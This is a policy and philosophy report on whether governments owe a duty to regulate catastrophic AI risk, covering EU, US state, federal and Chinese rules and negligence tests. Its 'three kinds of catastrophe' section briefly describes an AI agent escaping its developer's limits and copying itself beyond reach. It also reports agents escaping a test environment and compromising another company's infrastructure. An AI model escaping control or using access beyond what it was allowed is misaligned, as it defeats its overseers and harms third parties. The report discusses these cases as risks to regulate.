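# Whether governments owe a duty to regulate catastrophic risks from advanced AI

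## What the question asks and what governments have done so far

The debate over a duty to regulate advanced AI is about what governments owe the public when private companies build a technology that could cause a catastrophe. Some people argue that a government is negligent if it knows of such a danger and sets no binding rules. Others answer that no law imposes such a duty, or that rules written now would come too early or regulate the wrong things. Philosophers, lawyers and politicians disagree partly because they use the word "duty" to mean different things.

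"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, contrasts them with the narrow tools that employers, landlords and courts use to score people. The harms from those tools are frequent and familiar, but frontier models can do such a wide range of tasks that it is much harder to say how bad the worst harm could be. The policy analyst Dean Ball doubts that a central regulator would work well, but he still thinks the frontier deserves special attention. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that dangerous new abilities are most likely to appear there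 first, and that the firms are few enough to monitor through the law.

A duty to regulate is an obligation to restrain private conduct with binding rules. The dispute is over whether a state must make such rules for a dangerous industry, since hardly anyone doubts that it is permitted to.

### Three kinds of catastrophe

In this debate, a catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to society, up to human extinction. People who worry about this risk think AI could cause such harm in three ways.

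One route to catastrophe is deliberate misuse, where a model might give someone with no laboratory training expert help in making and releasing a pathogen. Another is loss of human control, in which an AI agent (a system that acts by itself over many steps) gets past the limits its developer set, copies itself onto outside computers and keeps operating where nobody can stop it. A milder, related incident has already happened. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 and compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. The last route is a large accident, in which a model's mistake kills people although nobody attacked anything and the model didn't resist its operators. For example, a model that balances a power grid might misread an unusual winter load and leave a whole region without electricity for a week.

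Legislators have drawn the boundary in different places. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than mass death, but the incident must also take one of three forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The blackout fits none of these, however many people it kills. The EU's definition of "systemic risk" is looser and would probably cover the blackout, because it includes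 serious effects on public health, safety or society as a whole (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*).

### Four meanings of "governments owe a duty"

A moral duty does not depend on the law. If governments exist partly to protect people from dangers that individuals cannot prevent alone, a government might wrong its citizens by leaving a grave danger unregulated, even if it breaks no law.

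A political duty is one that officials owe to voters, who can vote them out for neglecting it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI law in July 2026, the Springfield Business Journal reported him telling his audience that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation". He was blaming elected officials in front of voters, not alleging that they had broken the law. In an April 2026 column in The Progressive, a student made the same kind of demand, urging readers to call their representatives and ask what their plan was for an AI catastrophe.

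A legal duty that a court can enforce needs a claimant with standing and a remedy, such as damages or an order to act. California's SB 53 creates some duties that at least resemble this. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for reports of AI incidents and, from 1 January 2027, to publish a yearly summary of them. California courts can order officials to carry out clear and specific duties like these. But the office has these duties because the legislature chose to pass the act, and nothing in the act would have allowed a court to order the legislature to pass it.

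Courts cannot enforce some legal duties. The clearest example, from outside AI, is Article 37 of India's constitution, which gives the state a duty to apply certain principles when making laws and, in the same sentence, bars courts from enforcing them. American executive orders often work in a similar way. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force within 30 days. The Attorney General had to comply, but the order's closing section denies every outside party any right to enforce it against the government. Many obligations between states are also unenforceable in court, because no court has jurisdiction over the dispute.

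Distinguishing these matters because people often present an argument for one as an argument for another. A judge who dismisses a lawsuit over missing AI rules has ruled on the powers of courts without settling the moral question. It is just as common for someone to show convincingly that a government ought to act and then call its failure to do so "negligence", which suggests a legal claim that may not exist.

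### No policy, restraint and weak policy

"The government has done nothing" can also describe three different situations. A government may never have considered the matter, may have considered it and decided to hold back for stated reasons, or may have passed binding rules that require little. The first is the easiest to criticize, because the critic only has to show that a responsible government would have considered the matter. A critic of the second has to rebut the government's reasons, and a critic of the third has to show that a stronger policy was available and that its benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks.

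The US federal government belongs mostly in the second group. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 commits the country to a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Its stated reasons are that the United States is racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI and that fifty separate state regimes would burden companies, especially start-ups. These reasons hardly address catastrophic risk. The order calls for a framework that protects children, prevents censorship, respects copyright and safeguards communities, but it contains no provision on mass-casualty weapons or loss of control. Federal agencies do test some frontier models for national security risks with the developers' agreement, but the order's lack of binding rules on catastrophic risk seems more like an omission than a considered refusal.

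A government that holds back on regulation can also prepare for catastrophic risks. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI defend what they call "radical optionality", in which governments avoid overregulation in the short term while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers they would need if things went badly. They think such capacity takes years to build. If they are right, a government that holds back and prepares is much better placed than one that only holds back, even though both have few rules.

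California's SB 53 is an obvious example for anyone who argues that existing AI laws are weak. According to an analysis written for the California Legislature, amendments cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. As a result, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, and all anyone needs to run it) under the act's theft category unless the theft led to death or injury.

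### Binding rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is the strictest of the main laws. It places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the EU market, and heavier ones on providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. The duty to mitigate is the most relevant to this report. Article 55, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires these providers to run adversarial tests and address risks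 from a model's development as well as its sale and use.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market. These powers apply wherever a company is headquartered, and refusing an information request is itself a finable offence, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

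It is less certain whether the Commission can use all this. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All covered developers must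 report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

The act leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer, so a company that promises little and keeps its promise has complied. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The EU's ceiling for the same company would be about fifteen times as high, and it rises with revenue, reaching $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion.

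Ball observed in 2025 that computing thresholds like this one had missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. California's law partly addresses this by counting later training toward the computing total, and from 2027 it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

New York has enacted a law similar to California's, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendments in March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions and most of its duties but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. Fines for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a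 disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The act expressly gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its act resembles the other two but goes further by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, but the audits and safety frameworks start only in 2028. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will run the same models everywhere (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).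 That seems right as a description of business practice, but it also means that Ohio residents depend for protection on legislators they don't elect in California, New York and Illinois.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and bind companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep unlawful content out of their outputs, and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Penalties come mainly from existing laws on cybersecurity and data, and regulators can order a provider to suspend its service. The Measures go further than the American state laws by imposing binding requirements before release. But they mainly address what chatbots tell the public, and they exempt models that a company develops without offering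 them to the public, where a loss of control might well begin. Chinese authorities have addressed catastrophic misuse and loss of control in a separate, voluntary governance framework.

### The federal attempts to override state law

Unlike California, which has SB 53, the United States has no federal statute on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI. General laws, such as those on fraud and product safety, still apply. An executive order from President Biden required developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then, federal efforts have focused mainly on preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law.

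An attempt to block state AI laws failed in Congress in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Trump's order that December directs a new Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, tells the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, and makes the states on that list ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The only state law it names is Colorado's, which dealt with algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophic risk. In March 2026 the White House released a framework asking Congress to preempt state laws, but its recommendations are nonbinding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). That July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where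 the two conflict.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has objected at each step that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this. The objection is strong as it applies to the president, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and this one only directs lawyers to argue in court that particular statutes are invalid. Colorado replaced its law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against the state. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces this sequence and notes that none of the year's main federal actions was a statute.

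Congress could preempt state laws by statute, which the order cannot do. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state laws contain. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead, so that states could keep more protective ones.

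## The moral argument for a duty to protect

The US federal government has tried to remove state rules on AI and has put no binding rules on catastrophic risk in their place. Whether it wrongs anyone by this is a moral question, and people who think it does usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. States owe the people under them protection from grave, preventable harm by third parties.
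2. Frontier AI poses a risk of such harm.
3. Neither individuals nor competing developers can remove that risk alone.
4. Regulation would reduce it at an acceptable cost.

So states ought to regulate frontier AI.

The premise about protection is a general claim about what states are for, and it doesn't depend on AI. The other three premises are mostly factual. The claim that frontier AI poses a risk requires only a real chance of catastrophe, and the strength of the evidence for that chance depends on what governments can find out.

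### Why a state has to protect people

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government would live in a state of war, and that they obey a sovereign in exchange for protection. He wrote in the chapter *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative* that the sovereign holds power for the purpose of securing "the safety of the people". The sovereign does this by instructing the public and by making and carrying out good laws, which Hobbes compares to hedges that keep travellers on the road without stopping them. But his sovereign answers for this duty only to God, so subjects cannot hold a negligent sovereign to account.

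John Locke started from rights that people have before any government exists. His basic rule, quoted in Libertarianism.org's guide to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is that "no one ought to harm another in his life, health, liberty or possessions". Individuals may use force to uphold this rule and may authorize others to do so for them. A Lockean government therefore does a job that people have delegated to it.

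Attanasio (2015) points out in *The State Obligation to Protect* that neither philosopher explained at much length why an existing government must keep protecting people from one another. Attanasio argues that it must because the state is a fiduciary, meaning a party that holds power over other people's affairs and must use it for their benefit, as a trustee does. Almost everyone wants to be safe from violence, whatever else they want, so a state that reasonably advances people's purposes has to keep them safe. Attanasio rejects the alternative explanation that a state implicitly promises protection when it claims a monopoly on legitimate force.

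Attanasio writes about violence, such as killings by drug cartels and paramilitaries, and an AI accident is not violence. But his reasoning seems to apply to AI accidents too, because a person who dies in a week-long blackout wanted to live as much as a person who dies in a shooting. The word "reasonably" limits the duty, since a trustee need not spend the whole estate on removing every small risk.

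The monopoly of force might still support the duty by making states complicit in harms that they stop people from preventing. In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, the philosopher Adam Hosein imagines a man who is ready to parry an attacker's baseball bat with a cricket bat, until a bystander ties his hands. The attacker breaks the man's legs, but the bystander shares the blame. States also restrict self-defence. For example, a resident who thinks that a nearby data centre is about to release a dangerous model may not cut its power cable. Hosein doubts that this makes the state complicit, because limits on self-help leave everyone safer and so wrong nobody. He adds that many victims could not have defended themselves anyway. This is usually true of AI risks, since individuals cannot fight off an engineered pandemic, so the trustee's role gives a better reason for the duty than the monopoly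 of force does.

### The minimal state and the asteroid

Libertarians accept a much narrower duty. Robert Nozick concluded in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a state is justified only if it limits itself to tasks such as protecting people against force, theft and fraud, and enforcing contracts. In his view, the state may not force some citizens to help others, or forbid things for people's own good.

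Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and only the state can deflect it. The scenario is plausible, since NASA successfully tested a deflection in 2022, according to *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*. Most people would say the state must act, but a contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy disagreed in *Asteroid defense and libertarianism* (2011). The contributor argued that taxation violates rights, so it is acceptable only to prevent worse violations, and an asteroid violates nobody's rights. On this view, the state could tax people to deflect the asteroid if news of the impact would set off looting, because looters do violate rights, but not if the public never found out. The contributor admitted being uncomfortable with this.

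Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has reason to accept a duty to protect people even from natural disasters, a broader duty than the argument about AI requires. But even those who accept the conclusion can think that the state must deal with AI, because AI companies, unlike asteroids, are run by people whose actions endanger others. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to help design a plague and then releases it, he has plainly used force against the victims.

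Even a minimal state needs some policy on risks that people impose on others. Waiting until somebody has violated a right, as a libertarian might prefer, is a bad policy if the first violation could kill everyone. Nozick devoted a whole chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* to acts that only risk violating rights, and Reason's article of the same name describes it as the central chapter of the book's first part. Huemer (2020) thinks that political freedom has been an almost unmitigated good until now, but that freedom combined with technology creates existential risk. A free society can live with more crime than a police state when criminals carry knives, but it might not survive if any of them could build a plague.

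### Allowing harm and doing harm

Another objection is that if a model causes a disaster, the developer or a terrorist who misused the model did the harm, and a state that failed to regulate only allowed it. Many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it. In a standard example, a driver rushing to save five drowning people finds an injured man lying in the road. Most people think she may not run him over, even though the five will die if she stops.

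But allowing harm can still be a terrible wrong. Hosein discusses a case from the legal philosopher Michael Moore, in which a father poisons his son to collect on a life insurance policy. The mother, who had no part in the poisoning, has the antidote but withholds it so that she can collect on a policy of her own. The father seems worse, but nobody would say the mother did nothing wrong. If a state is a trustee, it has a special responsibility like the mother's, whatever its motives. The driver's case is also a poor analogy for regulation, because she can save the five only by killing someone, while a state that regulates AI imposes expense and delay on companies.

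Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule reject the distinction between acts and omissions for governments. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), they assume for the sake of argument that each execution deters about eighteen murders, and conclude that a state without the death penalty is choosing a policy under which more innocent people die. They argue that governments always choose one set of rules or another. When a court refuses to stop a factory from polluting a neighbour's air, it gives the factory a right to pollute. By the same reasoning, a government that lets AI developers release whatever they like has given them a right to endanger everyone else.

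Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, replies that even if a government has special moral duties, its failure to deter a murder need not be as bad as killing someone. Hosein adds that fewer people would also have died if the driver had run over the man in the road, yet she killed nobody by stopping. These replies seem right, but they give little support to an opponent of AI regulation. They show that letting people die differs from killing them, and a government can have a duty to protect people even if the two are not equally bad.

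### Licences, subsidies and purchases

States often do more than fail to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* summarizes Philippa Foot's distinction between four ways of being involved in a harmful chain of events. A person can start it, keep it going when it would have stopped, remove a barrier that would have stopped it, or fail to stop it. Foot counted the first two as doing harm and the last two as allowing it.

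If the law bans untested models and an agency approves one that later causes a disaster, Foot would say that the agency allowed the harm, because the licence removed a barrier to it. The agency also gave its permission. Hosein argues that a state does not authorize everything it fails to prohibit, but a state that has issued a licence cannot use this defence. A state with a licensing system may therefore bear more responsibility for a particular disaster than a state with no rules, even if its system has made everyone much safer. A government that avoided licensing for this reason would be putting its own moral record ahead of the public's safety.

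Subsidies bring a state closer to doing harm. In Foot's terms, public money that rescues a dangerous project from bankruptcy sustains it. Hosein holds that people become accomplices when they encourage a wrong or deliberately supply the means for it, as Sudan's government did when it armed the Janjaweed militia for raids in Darfur. A government that pays for AI developers' computing power does not want a catastrophe, so it isn't an accomplice in that way. It is more like someone who lends a car to a driver they know is reckless, and who is more than a bystander to a crash even though they didn't intend it.

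Government purchases vary more in how much they influence what developers build. An agency that buys a few thousand chatbot subscriptions probably makes no difference to the developer's next model, whereas a defence ministry that commissions a more autonomous model is helping to create it. The ministry would have a poor excuse if it said that another customer would have paid for the same model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death when a colleague would have done it in his absence. The colleague's readiness does not make the officer any less guilty.

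Federal preemption of state AI laws raises a further problem, because it may count as doing harm rather than merely allowing it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that removing a barrier can count as merely allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it. In his example, a firefighter sets up a net under a falling man, and an enemy who pulls it away kills the man rather than merely letting him die. If Congress overrode California's SB 53 and put nothing in its place, it would likewise be removing a protection that California had provided. Congress could answer that the two governments act as a team, which McMahan's account allows for, or that SB 53 was too weak to have protected anyone.

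### Why developers cannot solve the problem alone

An individual can do very little about the risk. Someone who refuses to use chatbots is as exposed to an engineered pandemic as someone who uses them every day.

Developers could do much more, but competition gives each of them a reason not to. Suppose two developers, A and B, share a market worth 12 units of profit, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If they choose the same pace, each earns 6. If only one is fast, it earns 10 and its rival earns 2. Each fast developer also raises the risk of a catastrophe, at an expected cost of 3 to each developer. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

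| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| A is fast | 7, −1 | 0, 0 |

If company B is careful, company A gets 7 by being fast and 6 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being fast and −1 by being careful. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both end up with 0, although they could have had 6 each by being careful. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. A promise to slow down would not solve it, because each company would gain by breaking the promise.

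A fine for racing would solve this problem if it were larger than 1, the amount a company gains by racing after accounting for its own share of the risk. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is probably too small, because a lead over a rival is likely to be worth far more to a company with revenue above $500 million. The table also leaves out the public, who would suffer most of the harm, so even two companies that cooperated perfectly might accept more danger than the public would.

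The result depends on the numbers. Being fast always gains a company 4 in market share, so if each company counted the harm from its own added risk as more than 4, both would choose to be careful and the race would end without any law. Some company leaders say the danger is grave. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, points out that OpenAI's Sam Altman signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, yet kept leading one of the companies in the race. Such leaders may think their rivals would be less careful with the lead, or they may expect somebody else to deal with the problem. According to *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an essay accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Google's chief executive called the underlying risk "pretty high" but expected humanity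 to rally against it as it grew. The essay adds that most politicians expect the engineers to solve it.

A single state cannot fully solve the problem either. The economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted public goods by whose efforts they depend on, as the Richmond Fed explains. One country can deflect an asteroid for everyone, but cutting greenhouse gases takes effort from all countries. AI safety may be harder than both, because one careless developer could cause a disaster however careful the rest were. A state can change the incentives of companies it governs, but it has much less influence over those abroad. States may also end up in a similar race with one another.

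### A laboratory that could kill everyone

Suppose a private laboratory plans an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. The laboratory gets the benefits, and billions of people who never agreed to it share the risk. Hardly anyone would let the laboratory decide for itself whether to go ahead.

Physicists had a dispute of this kind over whether a particle collider at Brookhaven, a US laboratory, might create a hypothetical kind of matter that would consume the planet. There were convincing theoretical reasons to think this impossible, and one group also used astronomical data to argue that the chance was below one in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to calling that limit safe. With six billion people alive, a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone amounts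 to 120 expected deaths, and Kent thought it clear that nobody would have authorized a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

He then compared the limit with an ordinary safety rule. British guidelines required nuclear waste sites to keep the risk of certain serious accidents below one in a million per year, and such an accident might kill about five people. Killing six billion would be roughly a billion times worse, even without counting people not yet born, so a consistent limit would be about a billion times lower, at 10^-15 per year.

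Kent was discussing upper limits on the risk, and the true risk may well have been zero. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, thought it "absurd" to multiply such a small probability by the world's population. Some suspicion of this method is healthy, because any probability, however small, can look intolerable if the imagined disaster is large enough. But people who worry about frontier AI mostly have far higher probabilities in mind. Kent's complaint about procedure applies more directly to AI. The physicists the laboratories consulted had applied their own standards of acceptable risk, and he wanted society to agree on limits in advance, with advice from experts who had no stake in the experiment. AI developers are in much the same position as those physicists when they write their own safety frameworks, as SB 53 lets them do.

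### To whom states owe protection

On Attanasio's account, a state is the trustee of everyone in its territory, so a French tourist in Chicago has a claim to its protection, just as a citizen does. It is less clear what the United States owes to people in France, whom it does not govern. But it does govern companies whose models could kill the French, who have no vote on how it uses that power. At the least, it seems wrong for a state to let companies in its territory endanger outsiders in ways it would not accept for its own residents. A model that might kill everyone threatens both groups, so a rule made to protect Americans would protect the French too. The distinction between residents and outsiders would matter if a government kept a dangerous model off its own market but let developers export it.

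Arguments about extinction often appeal to people who do not exist yet. Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Its recent defenders all rely on the future's astronomical scale, according to Tarsney and Thomas's *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020). Kent roughly estimates 10^17 future lives, assuming that ten billion people at a time live for a hundred years each over the billion years that Earth may have left. Counting them would lower his limit from 10^-15 to 10^-22 per year.

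It is unclear whether a state can owe future people protection from extinction. The British guidelines give people born later at least as much protection as people alive today, but a waste site threatens people who will exist in any case. If humanity went extinct, future people would never exist, and it is hard to say who would have a complaint.

The case for regulation does not depend on how much future people count. Suppose a country of 70 million people faces a one-in-10,000 chance that frontier AI will kill all of them. The expected toll is 7,000 deaths, all among people alive today. A government that would shut down a factory certain to kill 7,000 residents can take this risk seriously without a view about the distant future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar case with standard cost-benefit methods. Counting future people does affect how much a state should give up for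 safety, which would matter most if regulation turned out to be very expensive.

Concern for descendants may also motivate people less than expected. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which a higher risk of extinction makes a society more impatient, because long-term investments are worth little if nobody survives to enjoy them. This impatience weakens the incentive to reduce the risk. If the model is right, a government that waits for voters to demand protection may wait longer when the risk is higher.

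### Whether regulation would help

Many opponents of regulation dispute the last premise, that regulation would reduce the risk without unacceptable losses. It is harder to tell which tests or safeguards would prevent an AI catastrophe than whether an asteroid interceptor works. The public would also lose much less from stopping a collider than from stopping a technology that might speed up medicine. Even Hobbes, who wanted sovereigns to have nearly unlimited power, called unnecessary laws "traps for money". Critics of AI regulation argue that rules made now would come too early or aim at the wrong things, and both objections depend on what governments can know about the risk.

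Regulation also has to compare well with the alternatives. A state could, for example, fund safety research or build the expertise and legal powers to act quickly later. If the critics are right about regulation but the other three premises hold, the state still has to protect people in some other way.

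## When a government's inaction counts as negligence

A government can accept that it ought to protect people and still do too little. This failure is usually called negligence, which in everyday speech means taking less care against a foreseeable risk than a reasonable person would. Courts define negligence more strictly, and carelessness is only one of several things a claimant must prove.

### The four elements

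In English and American law, a negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The claimant must show that each is more likely than not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains.

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, mostly forbids people to injure one another and doesn't generally require them to help. A strong swimmer who watches a stranger drown, for example, has usually broken no law. A duty of care is therefore much harder to establish when a government has failed to regulate someone else than when a driver hits a pedestrian. A government that has not regulated AI looks more like the swimmer than the driver, and courts have been reluctant to treat it differently.

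A defendant breaches a duty of care by failing to take reasonable care, even if they sincerely tried. In the leading English case, a neighbour warned a farmer that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. The farmer's attempt to prevent a fire made one more likely, and the hayrick caught fire and burned down some nearby cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable. By the same standard, ministers would have to show that a reasonable government with the same information could have thought AI was safe, not just that they honestly thought so themselves.

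To prove causation, a claimant must show that the harm would probably not have happened if the government had acted. On the ordinary civil standard, this means that the missing rule would have removed more than half of the risk. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years is 3 in 1,000 without a certain rule and 2 in 1,000 with it. If the catastrophe happens without the rule, there is only a one-in-three chance that the rule would have prevented it, so the claim fails even if the rule would have cost almost nothing.

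Damage means that somebody has suffered an injury. A court cannot compensate people for a catastrophe that might happen, and if the catastrophe is human extinction, there will be nobody to compensate. The injury must also result from a wrong to the person who sues. As Cardozo (1928) wrote in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, "Proof of negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do." In that American case, railway guards dislodged a passenger's package of fireworks while helping him onto a moving train, and the explosion knocked over some scales that hit a woman further along the platform. She lost because the guards had not wronged her, even if they had wronged the passenger.

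### Negligence as a criticism

Outside court, people regularly criticize negligence that has not caused any harm, and they are often right to. A bus driver who reads messages at the wheel is negligent even on days when nobody gets hurt. The passengers cannot sue for damages, but they can demand that the company take him off the road.

To call a government negligent in this sense, a critic has to show that the government had a responsibility to deal with the risk, that it knew or should have known of the risk, and that it had a precaution available whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The critic doesn't have to wait for a disaster or prove what caused it. This is the more useful sense of the word for catastrophic risks, because the criticism is meant to get the government to act in time.

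Negligence is different from recklessness. An official is reckless if they knowingly run a serious and unjustified risk. A ministry that never asks whether chatbots can help people make pathogens is negligent. If it receives a convincing report that they can, and suppresses the report to avoid upsetting an investor, it is reckless.

Not every mistake is negligent. A government might consult competent people who disagree, weigh their advice, and wrongly conclude that the danger is small. If the conclusion was reasonable on the evidence, this is an honest misjudgment. Governments can also agree on all the facts and still make different choices. One might accept a year's delay to a new cancer drug in exchange for a slightly lower risk of a pandemic, and another might not. Calling either government negligent doesn't help settle which choice is better.

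The reasons a government gives for inaction therefore matter. Those in President Trump's order of December 2025 could be part of a reasonable case for holding back on regulation, but they aren't enough by themselves because they leave out catastrophic risk.

### Learned Hand's test

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about an accident in New York harbour in January 1944. Workers moving barges failed to secure the lines of one, the *Anna C*. It drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in its hull. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant, known as a bargee, had been ashore for 21 hours and made up a story to explain his absence. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for the sinking.

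Judge Learned Hand wrote that the care a barge owner owes depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if it omits precautions when B is less than P × L. Hand did not put numbers into the formula and held only that, given how busy the harbour was, it was fair to require an attendant on board during daylight working hours.

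For regulation, the formula needs a small change. Hand's P is the whole probability of harm, but a rule rarely removes a whole risk. If a licensing scheme would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 100 in 10,000 to 99 in 10,000, then using P would exaggerate its benefit a hundredfold. A better version is:

B < Δp × L

Here Δp is the amount by which the rule reduces the probability of the harm. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's test differed somewhat from the one economists now use under his name. Even so, Hand's treatment of the barge follows the same logic as Δp. Hand thought the workers would have ignored a bargee who told them to retie the lines, so the owner recovered all its losses from the collision. But a bargee on board would have noticed the leak and called the nearby tugs, which had pumps, so the owner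 had to bear a third of the losses from the sinking.

### A worked example

To compare lives with costs, governments use the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates every year, gives $14.2 million as the current official figure.

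Suppose a rule on frontier AI would reduce the chance of a disaster by 1 in 10,000, and the disaster would kill a million people. The rule would prevent 100 deaths in expectation, which at $14.2 million each is worth $1.42 billion. If the rule costs $500 million, a government that refuses to make it fails Hand's test. The table shows how the rule's value changes with the inputs.

| Reduction in the chance of disaster | If it would kill 1 million | If it would kill 100 million |
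|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $14.2 billion | $1.42 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.42 billion | $142 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $142 million | $14.2 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $14.2 million | $1.42 billion |

For a disaster that kills a million people, the $500 million rule is well worth its cost in the first two rows and not worth it in the last two. It breaks even when Δp, the reduction in risk, is about 1 in 28,000. Nobody can measure Δp well enough to say whether a real rule is above or below that figure. A government that requires seat belts can count road deaths before and after, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can count how many a rule prevents. One well-informed person could estimate Δp at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 1 million, and neither would be obviously unreasonable.

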